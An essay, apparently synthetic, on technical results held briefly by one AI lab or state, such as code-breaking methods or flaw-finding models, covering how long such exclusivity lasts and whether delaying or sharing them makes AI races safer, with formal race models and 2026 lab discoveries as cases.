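# Scarce technical solutions in a technology race: when to delay them and when to share them

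## What a scarce solution is and why it can unsettle a race

A strategically scarce solution is a technical result that gives its holder an advantage over rivals and that only one or a few companies, laboratories or states have for now. The phrase is not an established term. It goes with the argument that a short-lived monopoly on an important result can make a competition more dangerous for everyone in it. This argument has no single author. It combines ideas from work on cyber conflict, arms races, rivalry between firms and the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), and specialists dispute several of them.

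The simplest example of a scarce solution is a method for breaking a widely used code. Its holder can read or forge messages that everyone else still trusts, until the users change the code or a rival finds the same method. In December 2026, the leading AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that neither company will publish its methods.

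A tool that finds software flaws at scale is more clearly dual-use (useful for both protection and harm), since engineers can use the same list of flaws to repair them and intruders can use it to exploit them. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview can do both without human help, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. In August 2026 more than 100 companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The letter, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), refers to "a limited window" for defenders.

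The last example, a working method for controlling advanced AI, is still hypothetical. It would make an AI system do what its makers intend even if the system were more capable than they are. Whoever had the method could run systems that rivals could run only at great risk.

The exclusive period of a scarce solution lasts from the holder's discovery until a rival has the same solution or an equivalent. It ends through diffusion, the spread of the solution to more actors by sharing, copying, theft or independent discovery.

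A race is a contest in which being first brings a large reward and safety work slows a competitor down. The actor ahead is the leader and the actor behind is the laggard. Suppose two developers are building a technology that could cause an accident harmful to both. A developer that slows down to test lowers its own chance of winning, while its rival shares the benefit of avoiding an accident. Each therefore tends to test less than both would like. This incentive does not depend on the race having an end point. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, object to the word "race" because AI competition has no point at which somebody wins, and they think the rewards of a temporary lead are small. Yet they also expect developers who believe they are in a race to act as if they were, because each side sees the other's investment as a threat.

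### The argument in five steps

1. Only one or a few actors have the solution.
2. It gives them an advantage over their rivals.
3. The advantage will fade, so the holder has a reason to use it while it lasts.
4. Rivals foresee this, and they hurry, cut safety work or act first.
5. Delaying the solution, or spreading it, would therefore lower the danger.

A holder or official dealing with an actual solution can test the steps in roughly this order. Estimating how long the scarcity will last tests steps 1 and 3. Predicting whether rival developers will cut safety, and whether a rival state will attack, tests step 4. If the solution is a safety method, they also need to check steps 2 and 5, because such a method may confer little advantage or may raise the risk once people rely on it. Choosing among delay, staged release, shared access and selective publication applies step 5 to a particular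 case.

Step 2 is open to doubt. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon disputes the common assumption that the first owner of artificial general intelligence (AGI) could dominate other states. AGI is roughly a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Destroying a rival's nuclear forces in a single attack would require thousands of uncertain operations to succeed together without a realistic test beforehand, and the rival could add decoys and hidden weapons. Fearon argues that even a vastly richer state could not safely invade a nuclear power unless it destroyed those forces first.

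But the argument can still hold when the real advantage is small, if rivals believe it is large. Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst writing in the same collection, argues that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for stability than the actual rate of progress. A holder that knows its solution is modest still has to consider how rivals see it.

### Why a fading advantage invites use

The clearest treatment of step 3 comes from Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*. They consider an attacker who knows an undisclosed flaw in a target's computers and must choose when to exploit it. Two probabilities describe the flaw. Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still be usable in the next period if the attacker leaves it alone. Stealth, S, is the chance that it will still be usable after an attack. What the attacker can gain, the stakes s, varies from period to period, and the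 attacker picks a threshold T and strikes only when the stakes reach it. The value of holding the flaw is then

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w × (P − S)]

where G(T) is the average gain from a strike and w discounts the future. A high threshold saves the flaw for an important occasion, but the flaw may expire first.

Axelrod and Iliev work through an example in which the roll of a die sets the stakes, w is 0.9 and Stealth is half of Persistence. When Persistence is only 0.1, the best policy is to strike whatever the stakes, which gives a value of 3.66, compared with 1.09 for waiting for a six. When an unused flaw is certain to last, the attacker does best to wait for a four or higher. They interpret Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, in the same way. It relied on four previously unknown flaws, any of which someone might have found and fixed,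 so its makers had a reason to use it soon.

A short exclusive period works much like low Persistence, and this similarity is the best support for step 3. But the model also limits that step, because waiting is better when an unused resource lasts well, using it reveals it, and the largest stakes come in rare events. A code-breaking method can meet these conditions, and an intelligence agency that would reveal the method by acting on what it reads may prefer to wait years before doing so. The model also has no rival who sees the attacker's temptation and reacts to it, so the argument needs step 4 to cover that reaction.

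### What rivals do about it

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, distinguish three dangers in a race to build AI far more capable than people: a rival may overtake the state that started the race, the race may set off a war, and humanity may lose control of the AI. The reactions in step 4 lead to all three.

A rival's mildest reaction is to hurry, and stealing is one way to do that. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the bind this creates for a state that expects its project to give it a decisive military advantage. If rivals can spy on the project, they keep pace and the state loses its advantage. If they cannot, they have more reason to use force.

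Among companies, the reaction with the most direct evidence is cutting safety work. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. He adds that external testing before a release had shrunk to days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held a model for many months, though he grants that better testing procedures explain part of the change. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes the extreme case, in which a state launches an unfinished and unsafe system only to keep its rival from launching first.

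Acting first means preventive action, an attack or sabotage meant to stop a rival from gaining an advantage later. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats this as the normal outcome, arguing that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI and will disable projects that threaten one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* considers it much less likely. Its abstract puts the probability of war low in absolute terms, but says that an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI appears more likely than an attack to prevent one. If so, part of the danger comes from the leader, who has something to lose when the exclusive period ends.

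*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives two reasons why rivals would doubt the holder's promise not to exploit its lead. The holder makes the promise while other states can still punish it, but must keep its word after they no longer can. Its leaders may also change, or change their minds, once dominance comes within reach. But the paper also makes a point that weakens the case made by the five steps: if rivals expect the advantage to be temporary, the reassurance has to hold only until they catch up. A short exclusive period therefore gives the holder more reason to use the solution but gives rivals less reason to attack over it, and the argument alone cannot show which effect is larger.

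Sarah Kreps thinks the danger is that states miscalculate because they cannot tell what their rivals have. She thinks fast progress that others can observe would be safer than slow progress in secret. On her view, the holder of a scarce solution could calm a race somewhat by letting rivals see what it has, even without sharing it.

### Capabilities and safety methods, firms and states

The steps fit a scarce capability better than a scarce safety method. Rivals fear a code-breaking method because the holder can use it against them. With a control method, the more immediate problem is that rivals keep building powerful systems without it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a model in which accumulated safety knowledge lowers the chance of catastrophe at every later level of capability. Under the paper's assumed numbers, one year of ordinary safety research cuts the monthly hazard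 to about 36% of what it would have been. A holder who keeps such knowledge from a laggard leaves the laggard more likely to have accidents, which would harm the holder too. The case for sharing a pure safety method is therefore strong, but few methods are purely about safety. A technique that makes a powerful system obey also makes it more useful, including to an army.

Rivalry between firms also differs from rivalry between states because firms compete under laws and courts and can sometimes profit from disclosure. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) models two firms that do not know whether the first stage of a research problem has a solution. A firm that solves it early publishes at once to secure the reward, because its rival may well solve it too, while a firm that solves it late keeps quiet and waits for the rival to give up. So even firms do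 not always hoard a solution, and their choice depends on how soon they expect a rival to find it.

Secrecy causes a different problem when firms have agreed to go slowly. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a firm that secretly returns to full speed gains a lead of L × (1 − g), where L is the time before its rival detects it and g is the agreed pace as a share of full speed. If the agreed pace is half speed and detection takes six months, the lead is three months of full-speed progress, which the rival does not recover by racing afterwards. The firms can keep to the slow pace only if detection is quick enough.

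States can bomb, sabotage or go to war, which firms mostly cannot. But rivalry between firms is hard to separate from rivalry between states. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers consistently treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from the private company DeepMind, as an extension of American state power. A foreign government may therefore see a company's lead over a rival company as one country's lead over another.

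### Why delay and diffusion pull apart

The two remedies in Step 5, delay and diffusion, work in opposite directions. Delay means keeping a solution from everyone but its holder, or postponing the work that would find it. Diffusion means giving the solution to more actors so that it is no longer scarce.

Withholding a finished solution leaves it just as scarce, and lowers the danger only if the holder also refrains from using it and rivals believe this. Postponing the work does prevent the scarcity from arising, but a rival may get there first. Gan's model illustrates how long a leader can delay. The laggard's monthly progress is its own research plus about 11% of the gap between it and the leader, which represents what it can copy. When the leader halts, there is less to copy as the gap closes, so the laggard needs longer than its original lag to catch up. Gan sets the lag at six months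 and the catch-up time at twelve, both from a published scenario, and infers that copying supplies 81% of the laggard's initial progress. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates, but the model implies that a leader has less time to pause when copying is faster. Sharing solutions freely therefore reduces the time a holder has for delay.

There is also a case for sharing. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two states can maintain a mutual pause more easily when the winner's advantage is smaller, and sharing is one way to shrink that advantage. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) analyse a bargain in which the leader hands over some technical discoveries and the laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology. When the rewards for pre-eminence are high, the bargain depends on the size of the gap between them. But a shared solution seldom stays with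 the rival it was meant for. Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups with access to weapons of mass destruction than about war between great powers, and sharing a dual-use solution widely increases the first danger while reducing the second.

The holder also doesn't fully control which remedy it gets. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. According to Arbel and Tokson, the release alone showed competitors that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same type.

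Several partial measures lie between the extremes. Staged release gives some groups access before the full release, or gives them weaker versions first. Anthropic used staged release for Claude Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing. The aim is to give defenders a head start, a period when they have a new capability and attackers do not. Structured access lets others use a system under the holder's conditions without giving them the system itself. A publication norm is a shared rule or habit about what researchers publish, when, and in how much detail.

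All of these measures assume that scarcity is the problem. The plainest objection is that scarcity may be what allows a leader to be cautious. A leader far ahead can stop to test and lose only time, whereas one with a rival a month behind could lose the lead. Spreading the solution would then make the race closer and caution harder. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that advocates of fast AI development often invoke this "safety-buffer", but reply that rivals would feel no need to attack only in a race so close that each still expected to win, and that such a race would leave no buffer. Their reply assumes that the winner gains a decisive military advantage, which most scarce solutions do not offer. For those solutions, researchers can test the objection with formal models of races, by varying the gap between the competitors and observing how much risk each accepts. *International Races for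 Risky Technologies* (2022) does this for two states, and also varies how much safety reduces performance and how hostile the states are to each other.

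## Estimating how long a solution will stay scarce

A holder deciding whether to delay or share a solution needs a rough estimate of how long it will be the only one to have it. If that period is two weeks, holding back achieves little and can give defenders a head start of only days. If it is five years, there is time to negotiate. To estimate the period, the holder can list the events that would end it, estimate a rate for each, and revise those rates when something changes.

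### How an exclusive period ends

A solution stops being scarce if a rival discovers it independently, works it out from published hints, trains its own model on the outputs of the holder's model, steals it, or hires somebody who knows it. Scarcity also ends if somebody releases an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) good enough to rediscover the solution.

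The evidence on copying from hints is mostly a few well-known cases. The most useful is DeepSeek's R1, which followed OpenAI's o1 by four months, though this gap is only a rough guide because DeepSeek may have started work before o1 came out. Full publication reveals much more than hints do. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google, as Arbel and Tokson recount.

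Training on another model's outputs is called distillation. Anthropic has documented distillation campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax that, by Arbel and Tokson's account, involved more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which could pass for an ordinary busy customer. The figures show the scale of the effort but not how much the rivals gained. Distillation can draw only on what a model shows its users, so it threatens a flaw-finding model on public sale far more than a code-breaking method kept in-house.

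The rate of theft is harder to estimate, because a holder may never notice a successful theft. Arbel and Tokson know of at least one breach in which intruders took proprietary data from a major AI company, and they think such companies' defences are often too weak to stop a capable state. A holder should therefore assume a higher rate of theft than it finds in its own security logs. Arbel and Tokson give no figures for staff moves, but they count the poaching of researchers among the main ways AI advances spread. A departure matters more when the solution is something an employee can remember, such as a short algorithm, than when it is physical infrastructure, such as a data centre.

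Some leads last. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the most advanced chips, as cases where the leader stayed ahead for decades. Those leads depend on factories, enormous investment and manufacturing skill that is hard to write down. The holder of a solution can ask whether a competent rival who heard the central idea in one conversation could reproduce the result. For a mathematical attack on a code, the answer is probably yes.

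### A worked estimate

Suppose a holder has three rivals, and each has a constant discovery rate of 0.1 a month. In any short interval, a rival that does not yet have the solution finds it with a probability of 0.1 times the length of the interval in months. If the rivals work independently, their rates add up to 0.3, and the chance that none of them has the solution after t months is

exp(−0.3t)

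That gives 74% after one month, 41% after three and 17% after six. The mean exclusive period is 1/0.3, or 3.3 months. Rates for other routes are added in the same way, so a theft rate of 0.05 a month would raise the total to 0.35 and cut the mean to 2.9 months.

The mean is a poor number to plan with, because a holder that wants to be 90% sure no rival has caught up can count on only about eleven days.

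The calculation also assumes that the holder's success is not evidence of how close its rivals are. This assumption fails when everyone uses similar methods. Suppose the holder initially thought the problem was equally likely to be easy or hard for current methods. Each laboratory finds the solution at a rate of 0.19 a month if the problem is easy and 0.01 if it is hard, so the average is still 0.1. The holder found the solution soon after it began looking, which is 19 times more likely if the problem is easy, so the probability that it is easy rises from 50% to 95%. Its rivals are then probably close behind, and the chance that none of them has the solution after three months drops from 41% to 22%.

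The typical period gets shorter, but the mean stays at 3.3 months in this example because there is still a 5% chance that the problem is hard, in which case the period would average almost three years. Similarity among the rivals, by contrast, lengthens the period, because three laboratories trying the same approach amount to fewer than three separate searches.

News that a solution exists shortens the period in a simpler way, by raising every rival's rate. If rivals learn this after one month and each rate triples, the chance that none of them has caught up by month three is 12%.

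| Assumption | No rival after 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months | Median period | Mean period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent rivals | 74% | 41% | 17% | 2.3 months | 3.3 months |
| Shared methods | 59% | 22% | 7% | 1.3 months | 3.3 months |
| News after one month triples the rates | 74% | 12% | 1% | 1.4 months | 1.7 months |

Tripling may be too modest. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion and one of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry awards of $1 million each. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) dates the start of the effort to 1 September, after OpenAI researchers heard rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of the rumours about Anthropic's models,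 "We were curious if ours could do it too." According to The Next Web, about 10,000 AI agents then reached the result in roughly 88 hours. OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, had been working on closely related problems. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from their work, while Altman said the two approaches appeared to be different. OpenAI told Axios that it had not accessed the pair's data, but could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. A holder that does its research with a rival's tools should probably count usage data among the ways its work could reach that rival.

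The case shows how quickly a rival can act on a rumour, even one that reveals no method. But people heard about it because the search succeeded, and a rumour can greatly increase a rival's effort without making a hard problem easy. OpenAI had pointed its model at the other unsolved prize problems too, and one of them, P versus NP, was still open in November, as Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) notes.

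### How often people find the same software flaw

The rates in the example are invented. Real counts exist for software flaws, but they date from before AI systems did much of the searching. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND (2017) studied more than 200 undisclosed flaws and the code for exploiting them. They estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of such a stockpile within a year. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris (2017) looked for duplicate discoveries among more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including web browsers and Android, and estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws are rediscovered within a year.

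As constant monthly rates, these are about 0.005 and between 0.014 and 0.019 for all outsiders together. The worked example used 0.3. The two studies' figures differ partly because of what each could observe. Ablon and Bogart compared a private collection with public disclosures, so they would have missed anyone else who found a flaw and kept quiet. Herr and his colleagues counted reports to the software's maintainers, so they would have missed intruders, who also keep quiet about the flaws they find. Both figures are therefore likely to be too low for a holder worried about a secretive rival.

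A collection of flaws can lose its exclusivity quickly even when each flaw is unlikely to be rediscovered. If someone holds 50 flaws, each with a 5.7% chance of rediscovery within a year, there is only about a 5% chance that all 50 will still be unknown to others after that year. This matters for anyone with a tool that finds flaws at scale, because they will have many flaws to keep secret or get repaired.

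AI search has probably raised these rates in two ways. It lets many more people search, including attackers, whose use of AI rose sharply in autumn 2026. And people who run the same model on the same program are likely to look in the same places, so their discoveries overlap more than those of human specialists with different habits. As a purely hypothetical example, if AI made rediscovery ten times as fast, the 5.7% a year would become 44%. A planner who treats the 2017 numbers as current could therefore badly underestimate the chance of rediscovery, so they are better used as a floor.

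Defenders search for flaws with the same tools, and repairing a flaw makes it worthless to everyone. In terms of Axelrod and Iliev's model, rediscovery and repair both lower Persistence, so a holder that wants to exploit a flaw has more reason to do it soon.

### The lag between closed and open-weight models

When a few leading laboratories discover a solution independently, it is no longer scarce for those laboratories. A capable open-weight model can end the scarcity for nearly everyone, and nobody can recall the model once people have downloaded it.

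The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) reports that the gap was still a matter of months by mid-2026 and calls the pattern a "rubber-band dynamic". Späth thinks its future depends on whether companies can keep others from replicating their leading models more cheaply. If companies got much better at stopping distillation, the lag might grow.

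Epoch's three-month estimate compares models that the public can use, so it doesn't measure how long a solution found with an unreleased model will stay exclusive. The laboratories made their most striking discoveries of 2026 with models they had not released. If a laboratory finds a solution with an internal model, releases that model two months later, and an open-weight equivalent follows three months after that, outsiders get a comparable tool five months after the discovery. Even then, they may lack the computing power to use it in the same way, since few of them could run 10,000 agents for 88 hours. The estimate is also an average across general tests, so the lag in the relevant skill, such as cryptanalysis, may be longer or shorter.

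A solution will probably stop being scarce once a downloadable model can find it cheaply, even if the holder's known rivals work slowly. The holder can treat that date as a rough upper limit on how long it will keep its lead on the solution.

### Two laboratories and one algorithm

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic separately found fast algorithms for 3-SAT, a central problem in computer science. The problem is to decide whether a row of on/off switches can be set to satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule names positions for three switches, and at least one of the three must be as named. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) time on the hardest cases with n switches. Many other results about how hard problems are to solve assumed this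 hypothesis.

The two algorithms show that it is false. The main factor in the running time of OpenAI's is

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The exponent grows more slowly than n, so for large enough problems it drops below cn however small c is.

The dates matter most for estimating scarcity. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, using 14 million output tokens (the small pieces of text that a model produces). OpenAI's paper is dated 25 October, and the company announced the result the next day in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Anthropic released its paper after that and described the two discoveries as independent and concurrent.

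If Anthropic was first, its exclusive period lasted at most nine days. It was probably shorter, because OpenAI had brought in outside experts before it published, including Impagliazzo and Paturi, who helped prepare a clearer version. OpenAI did not ask them to sign confidentiality agreements, according to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, so the result could have spread without an announcement. If OpenAI's model found its algorithm after 16 October, OpenAI never had an exclusive period, although it may have believed that it did.

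Computational Complexity reports that by 28 October the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a follow-up proof that was simpler but did not achieve the best running time. According to Cook (2026), *An elementary refutation of ETH* provided a still simpler refutation a month later.

Two leading laboratories with similar models can solve the same well-known problem within days of each other. This more or less happened again with the weaknesses in cryptography that the two laboratories announced in December. This is the shared-methods case from the table, and it suggests that when a comparable laboratory is looking at the same problem, a leading laboratory should start by estimating that its solution will stay scarce for weeks.

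But coincidences attract more attention than solitary discoveries, and one match isn't enough to estimate how often the laboratories overlap. Earlier in October, OpenAI had released results on 372 mathematical problems, a figure that *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (Самойлова, 2026) also gives. To estimate the rate of overlap, one would need to know how many of those results Anthropic had also reached.

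The case is even weaker evidence of how long a state laboratory, a smaller company or a criminal group would have needed without a published proof. The hypothesis had stood for 27 years, and the people who simplified the proof in two days were specialists with a finished proof to read. Their speed measures how fast a solution spreads after publication.

At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, the successful run's 14 million tokens of output would cost $350. Failed attempts and checking would add to the bill, but the run itself needed little computing power. This suggests that those outsiders lacked the model rather than the computing power, and that rediscovering a result like this could be cheap once they have an equivalent model.

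The algorithm also gave its holders no practical advantage. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's method amounts to trying every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (the switches and rules above), which is far more than any computer can store. Lance Fortnow, writing in Computational Complexity, expects it never to beat the programs people already use for such problems. Neither company therefore had much reason to hide it, and no rival had a reason to steal it. Companies would have strong reasons to hide a practical code-breaking method, and rivals would have strong reasons to steal it. The 3-SAT case doesn't show whether secrecy would lengthen the exclusive period more than espionage would shorten it.

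### Signs that the estimate is too long

The most obvious sign that a solution may soon stop being scarce is that it was easy to find. If the holder's model found it in one run with little human guidance, a rival's model may find it just as easily. The holder can check this by giving the problem to public models, first without help and then with the information that a solution exists. If a public model succeeds only when told that a solution exists, a rumour could be enough to end the exclusive period.

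Even garbled rumours deserve attention. The assumed discovery rate should rise if a journalist asks about the right subject, a rival publishes a paper on a related problem, or hiring in the field suddenly increases. It should also rise if an employee who knows the method leaves, or if a cluster of new accounts asks the holder's model unusually similar questions.

A holder of software flaws can check its assumed rediscovery rate by counting how many of the flaws outsiders report. If it has a list of 50 and assumes a rate of 5.7% a year, it should expect about three reports in twelve months. If three arrive in the first month, the true rate is probably much higher, and the holder should plan for outsiders to find the rest at that faster rate.

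Rivals' silence is weak evidence that they lack a solution. Anthropic had its 3-SAT algorithm for about ten days before it published anything, and a laboratory with a code-breaking method would have reason to stay quiet for far longer. A holder should therefore base its estimate of how long the solution will stay scarce on what rivals' models can do.

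## Predicting whether rivals will cut safety

Rivals can react for as long as the exclusive period lasts, and one of the easiest ways for a laggard to catch up is to test less. It isn't clear whether a large lead makes this more likely. A laggard that is far behind may take risks because it can't catch up any other way, and then sharing a scarce solution would reduce the risk-taking. But it may instead decide that hurrying is pointless, and then sharing would only shrink the lead that lets the leader be cautious. Formal models can produce either result, depending on assumptions that an official can compare with an actual race.

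### How a lead can buy safety

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report published as a journal article in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so any increase in safety lowers the score by the same amount. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

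A team values winning with an AI that works at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's successful AI at 1 − e, where e (enmity) measures how bad a rival's win is for the team. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can respond in two ways:

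- It can accept defeat. This is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI works with probability s.
- It can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. This is worth about s − Δ, the probability that its own AI works.

The laggard therefore accepts defeat as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and his co-authors state the same rule. At that level, they explain, winning would not compensate the second team for the extra risk.

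With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the probability of disaster is 0.6. To overtake, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to 0.2. That would be worth 0.2 to it, the same as accepting defeat (0.5 × 0.4). With a lead of 0.4, the leader's safety rises to 0.8 and the probability of disaster falls to 0.2.

| Lead | Disaster if e = 0.25 | Disaster if e = 0.5 | Disaster if e = 1 |
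|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

Now suppose that the lead of 0.4 comes from a scarce solution and a leak halves the lead. The probability of disaster rises from 20% to 60%, although neither team has become more hostile or less competent. Spreading a solution can therefore make this kind of race more dangerous if it narrows the lead, which supports the view that scarcity allows a leader to be cautious.

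Deliberate sharing might be safer than a leak or theft because it can also reduce enmity, whereas a theft narrows the lead without building trust. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing discoveries and merging projects as ways to build trust. The leader's safety depends on the ratio of the lead to enmity, so sharing that halves the lead leaves the risk unchanged if it also halves enmity, and lowers the risk only if enmity falls by more than half.

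The same reasoning extends to a scarce safety method, which the model does not include. Suppose the method halves how much each unit of safety slows a team, the lead is 0.2 and e is 0.5. If both teams have the method, the leader's safety is 0.8, compared with 0.4 if neither has it. If only the leader has it, the leader can be completely safe and still win. The method therefore does the most good here when the leader keeps it, but only because the model counts just the winner's accidents.

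Some of the model's predictions are too extreme to take literally. It predicts that two equally capable teams will take no precautions and that disaster is certain, because the slightest advantage decides the race. The leader in the model also has no reason to finish sooner than it must, so it uses its whole lead for safety. A company that earns money from every month at the front might use much of its lead to stay there. A longer lead would then improve safety less than the formula implies, and losing it would matter less.

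### What rivals know about each other

Teams may not know how close their rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know even that. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to a maximum, µ. When µ is high, differences in capability tend to outweigh anything a team could gain by cutting safety. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 4, their formulas give a 23% probability of disaster if capabilities are public, 8% if each team knows only its own, and zero if no team knows even its own.

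Public knowledge is riskier in this example because the leader cuts safety whenever its rival is close. If capabilities are private, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only when the other team is weak too. With e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, however, private knowledge is riskier, with a 78% probability of disaster compared with 67% under public knowledge.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that the answer also turns on how decisively capability settles the race. They keep most of the earlier model but give the weaker side a chance of winning. A state whose score is higher by d wins with probability

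1 / (1 + exp(−md))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. An advantage of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20. When m is low, a state that cuts safety barely improves its chances, so both states are careful. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches Δ/e, the rule from the earlier model.

Learning about a rival can raise or lower the risk, because states compete less when they learn they are far apart but cut safety sharply when they learn they are close. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with e = 0.9 and µ = 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and riskier when m is above 6. That threshold applies only to this example, in which the two risks are similar anyway. With the same e and µ, the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice*, where the higher score always wins, give a risk of about 49%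 under both public and private knowledge.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the case of private knowledge with the race for intercontinental missiles. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four, when it had 40 itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented the race. Their example of public knowledge in a close race is Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that everyone could see in orbit, also in October 1957. The United States gave its delayed satellite programme priority again. After a failed attempt in December, it launched a satellite less than four months after Sputnik.

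These cases show how beliefs about a rival can speed up a programme, but they are weak evidence about whether such beliefs lead to cuts in safety. A country can build missiles quickly without skipping tests, and the researchers chose the cases to illustrate the model.

Decisiveness is hard to measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it is low when nobody knows which approach will work and high when the remaining steps are clear. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed so much that the United States could forecast when it would have a bomb. Secrecy and spending then increased, though the war is an obvious alternative explanation.

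A scarce solution can make a race more decisive. Once one laboratory has shown that an approach works, its rivals no longer have to wonder whether their effort will pay off. Exaggerated claims can have a similar effect. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about fast and certain progress could lead states to cut safety for very little gain.

A holder that reveals what it has in order to calm its rivals, as Sarah Kreps recommends, is therefore most likely to succeed when its lead is large and the outcome is still uncertain. When the rivals are nearly level and only a few clear steps remain, disclosure may frighten both into cutting tests. The model also leaves out the risk that disclosure helps rivals catch up, since its states have fixed capabilities. The rumours that preceded OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem suggest that real rivals can respond to news by finding the solution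 themselves.

### When the laggard gambles

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the laggard threatens to cut corners and the leader responds by lowering its own safety, so the laggard never wins. In *Safety Not Guaranteed: International Races for Risky Technologies* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), the laggard can carry out the threat. Two states learn about a technology over time, and in each period a state can either wait or deploy a version of it. A more capable version gives the state a better chance of winning, but the state understands it less well, so the danger of a shared disaster is greater.

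If enmity is moderate, or if the laggard is too weak to have much chance of winning, the laggard won't deploy anything dangerous unless it catches up. The race is then safer while the gap lasts, much as Armstrong and colleagues would predict. But a hostile and fairly capable laggard may deploy something dangerous because it sees no other way to win. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up. Stafford and colleagues add that the leader may also deploy early, to prevent its rival from taking that risk.

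This is the best formal support for the claim that scarcity destabilizes a race. It also exposes a practical difficulty, because a leader could do the most good by helping hostile, capable laggards but is least willing to help them.

Emery-Xu and colleagues note that enmity can be high because two states are old rivals, or because the technology would leave the loser much less secure. A code-breaking method that exposed every government's secrets could raise enmity between countries on decent terms, while a slightly better fighter jet would raise it little even between bitter rivals. In an extension of their model where states differ in how much they fear a disaster, a state takes fewer precautions when its rival fears one less, so a careless competitor can lower a careful one's standards.

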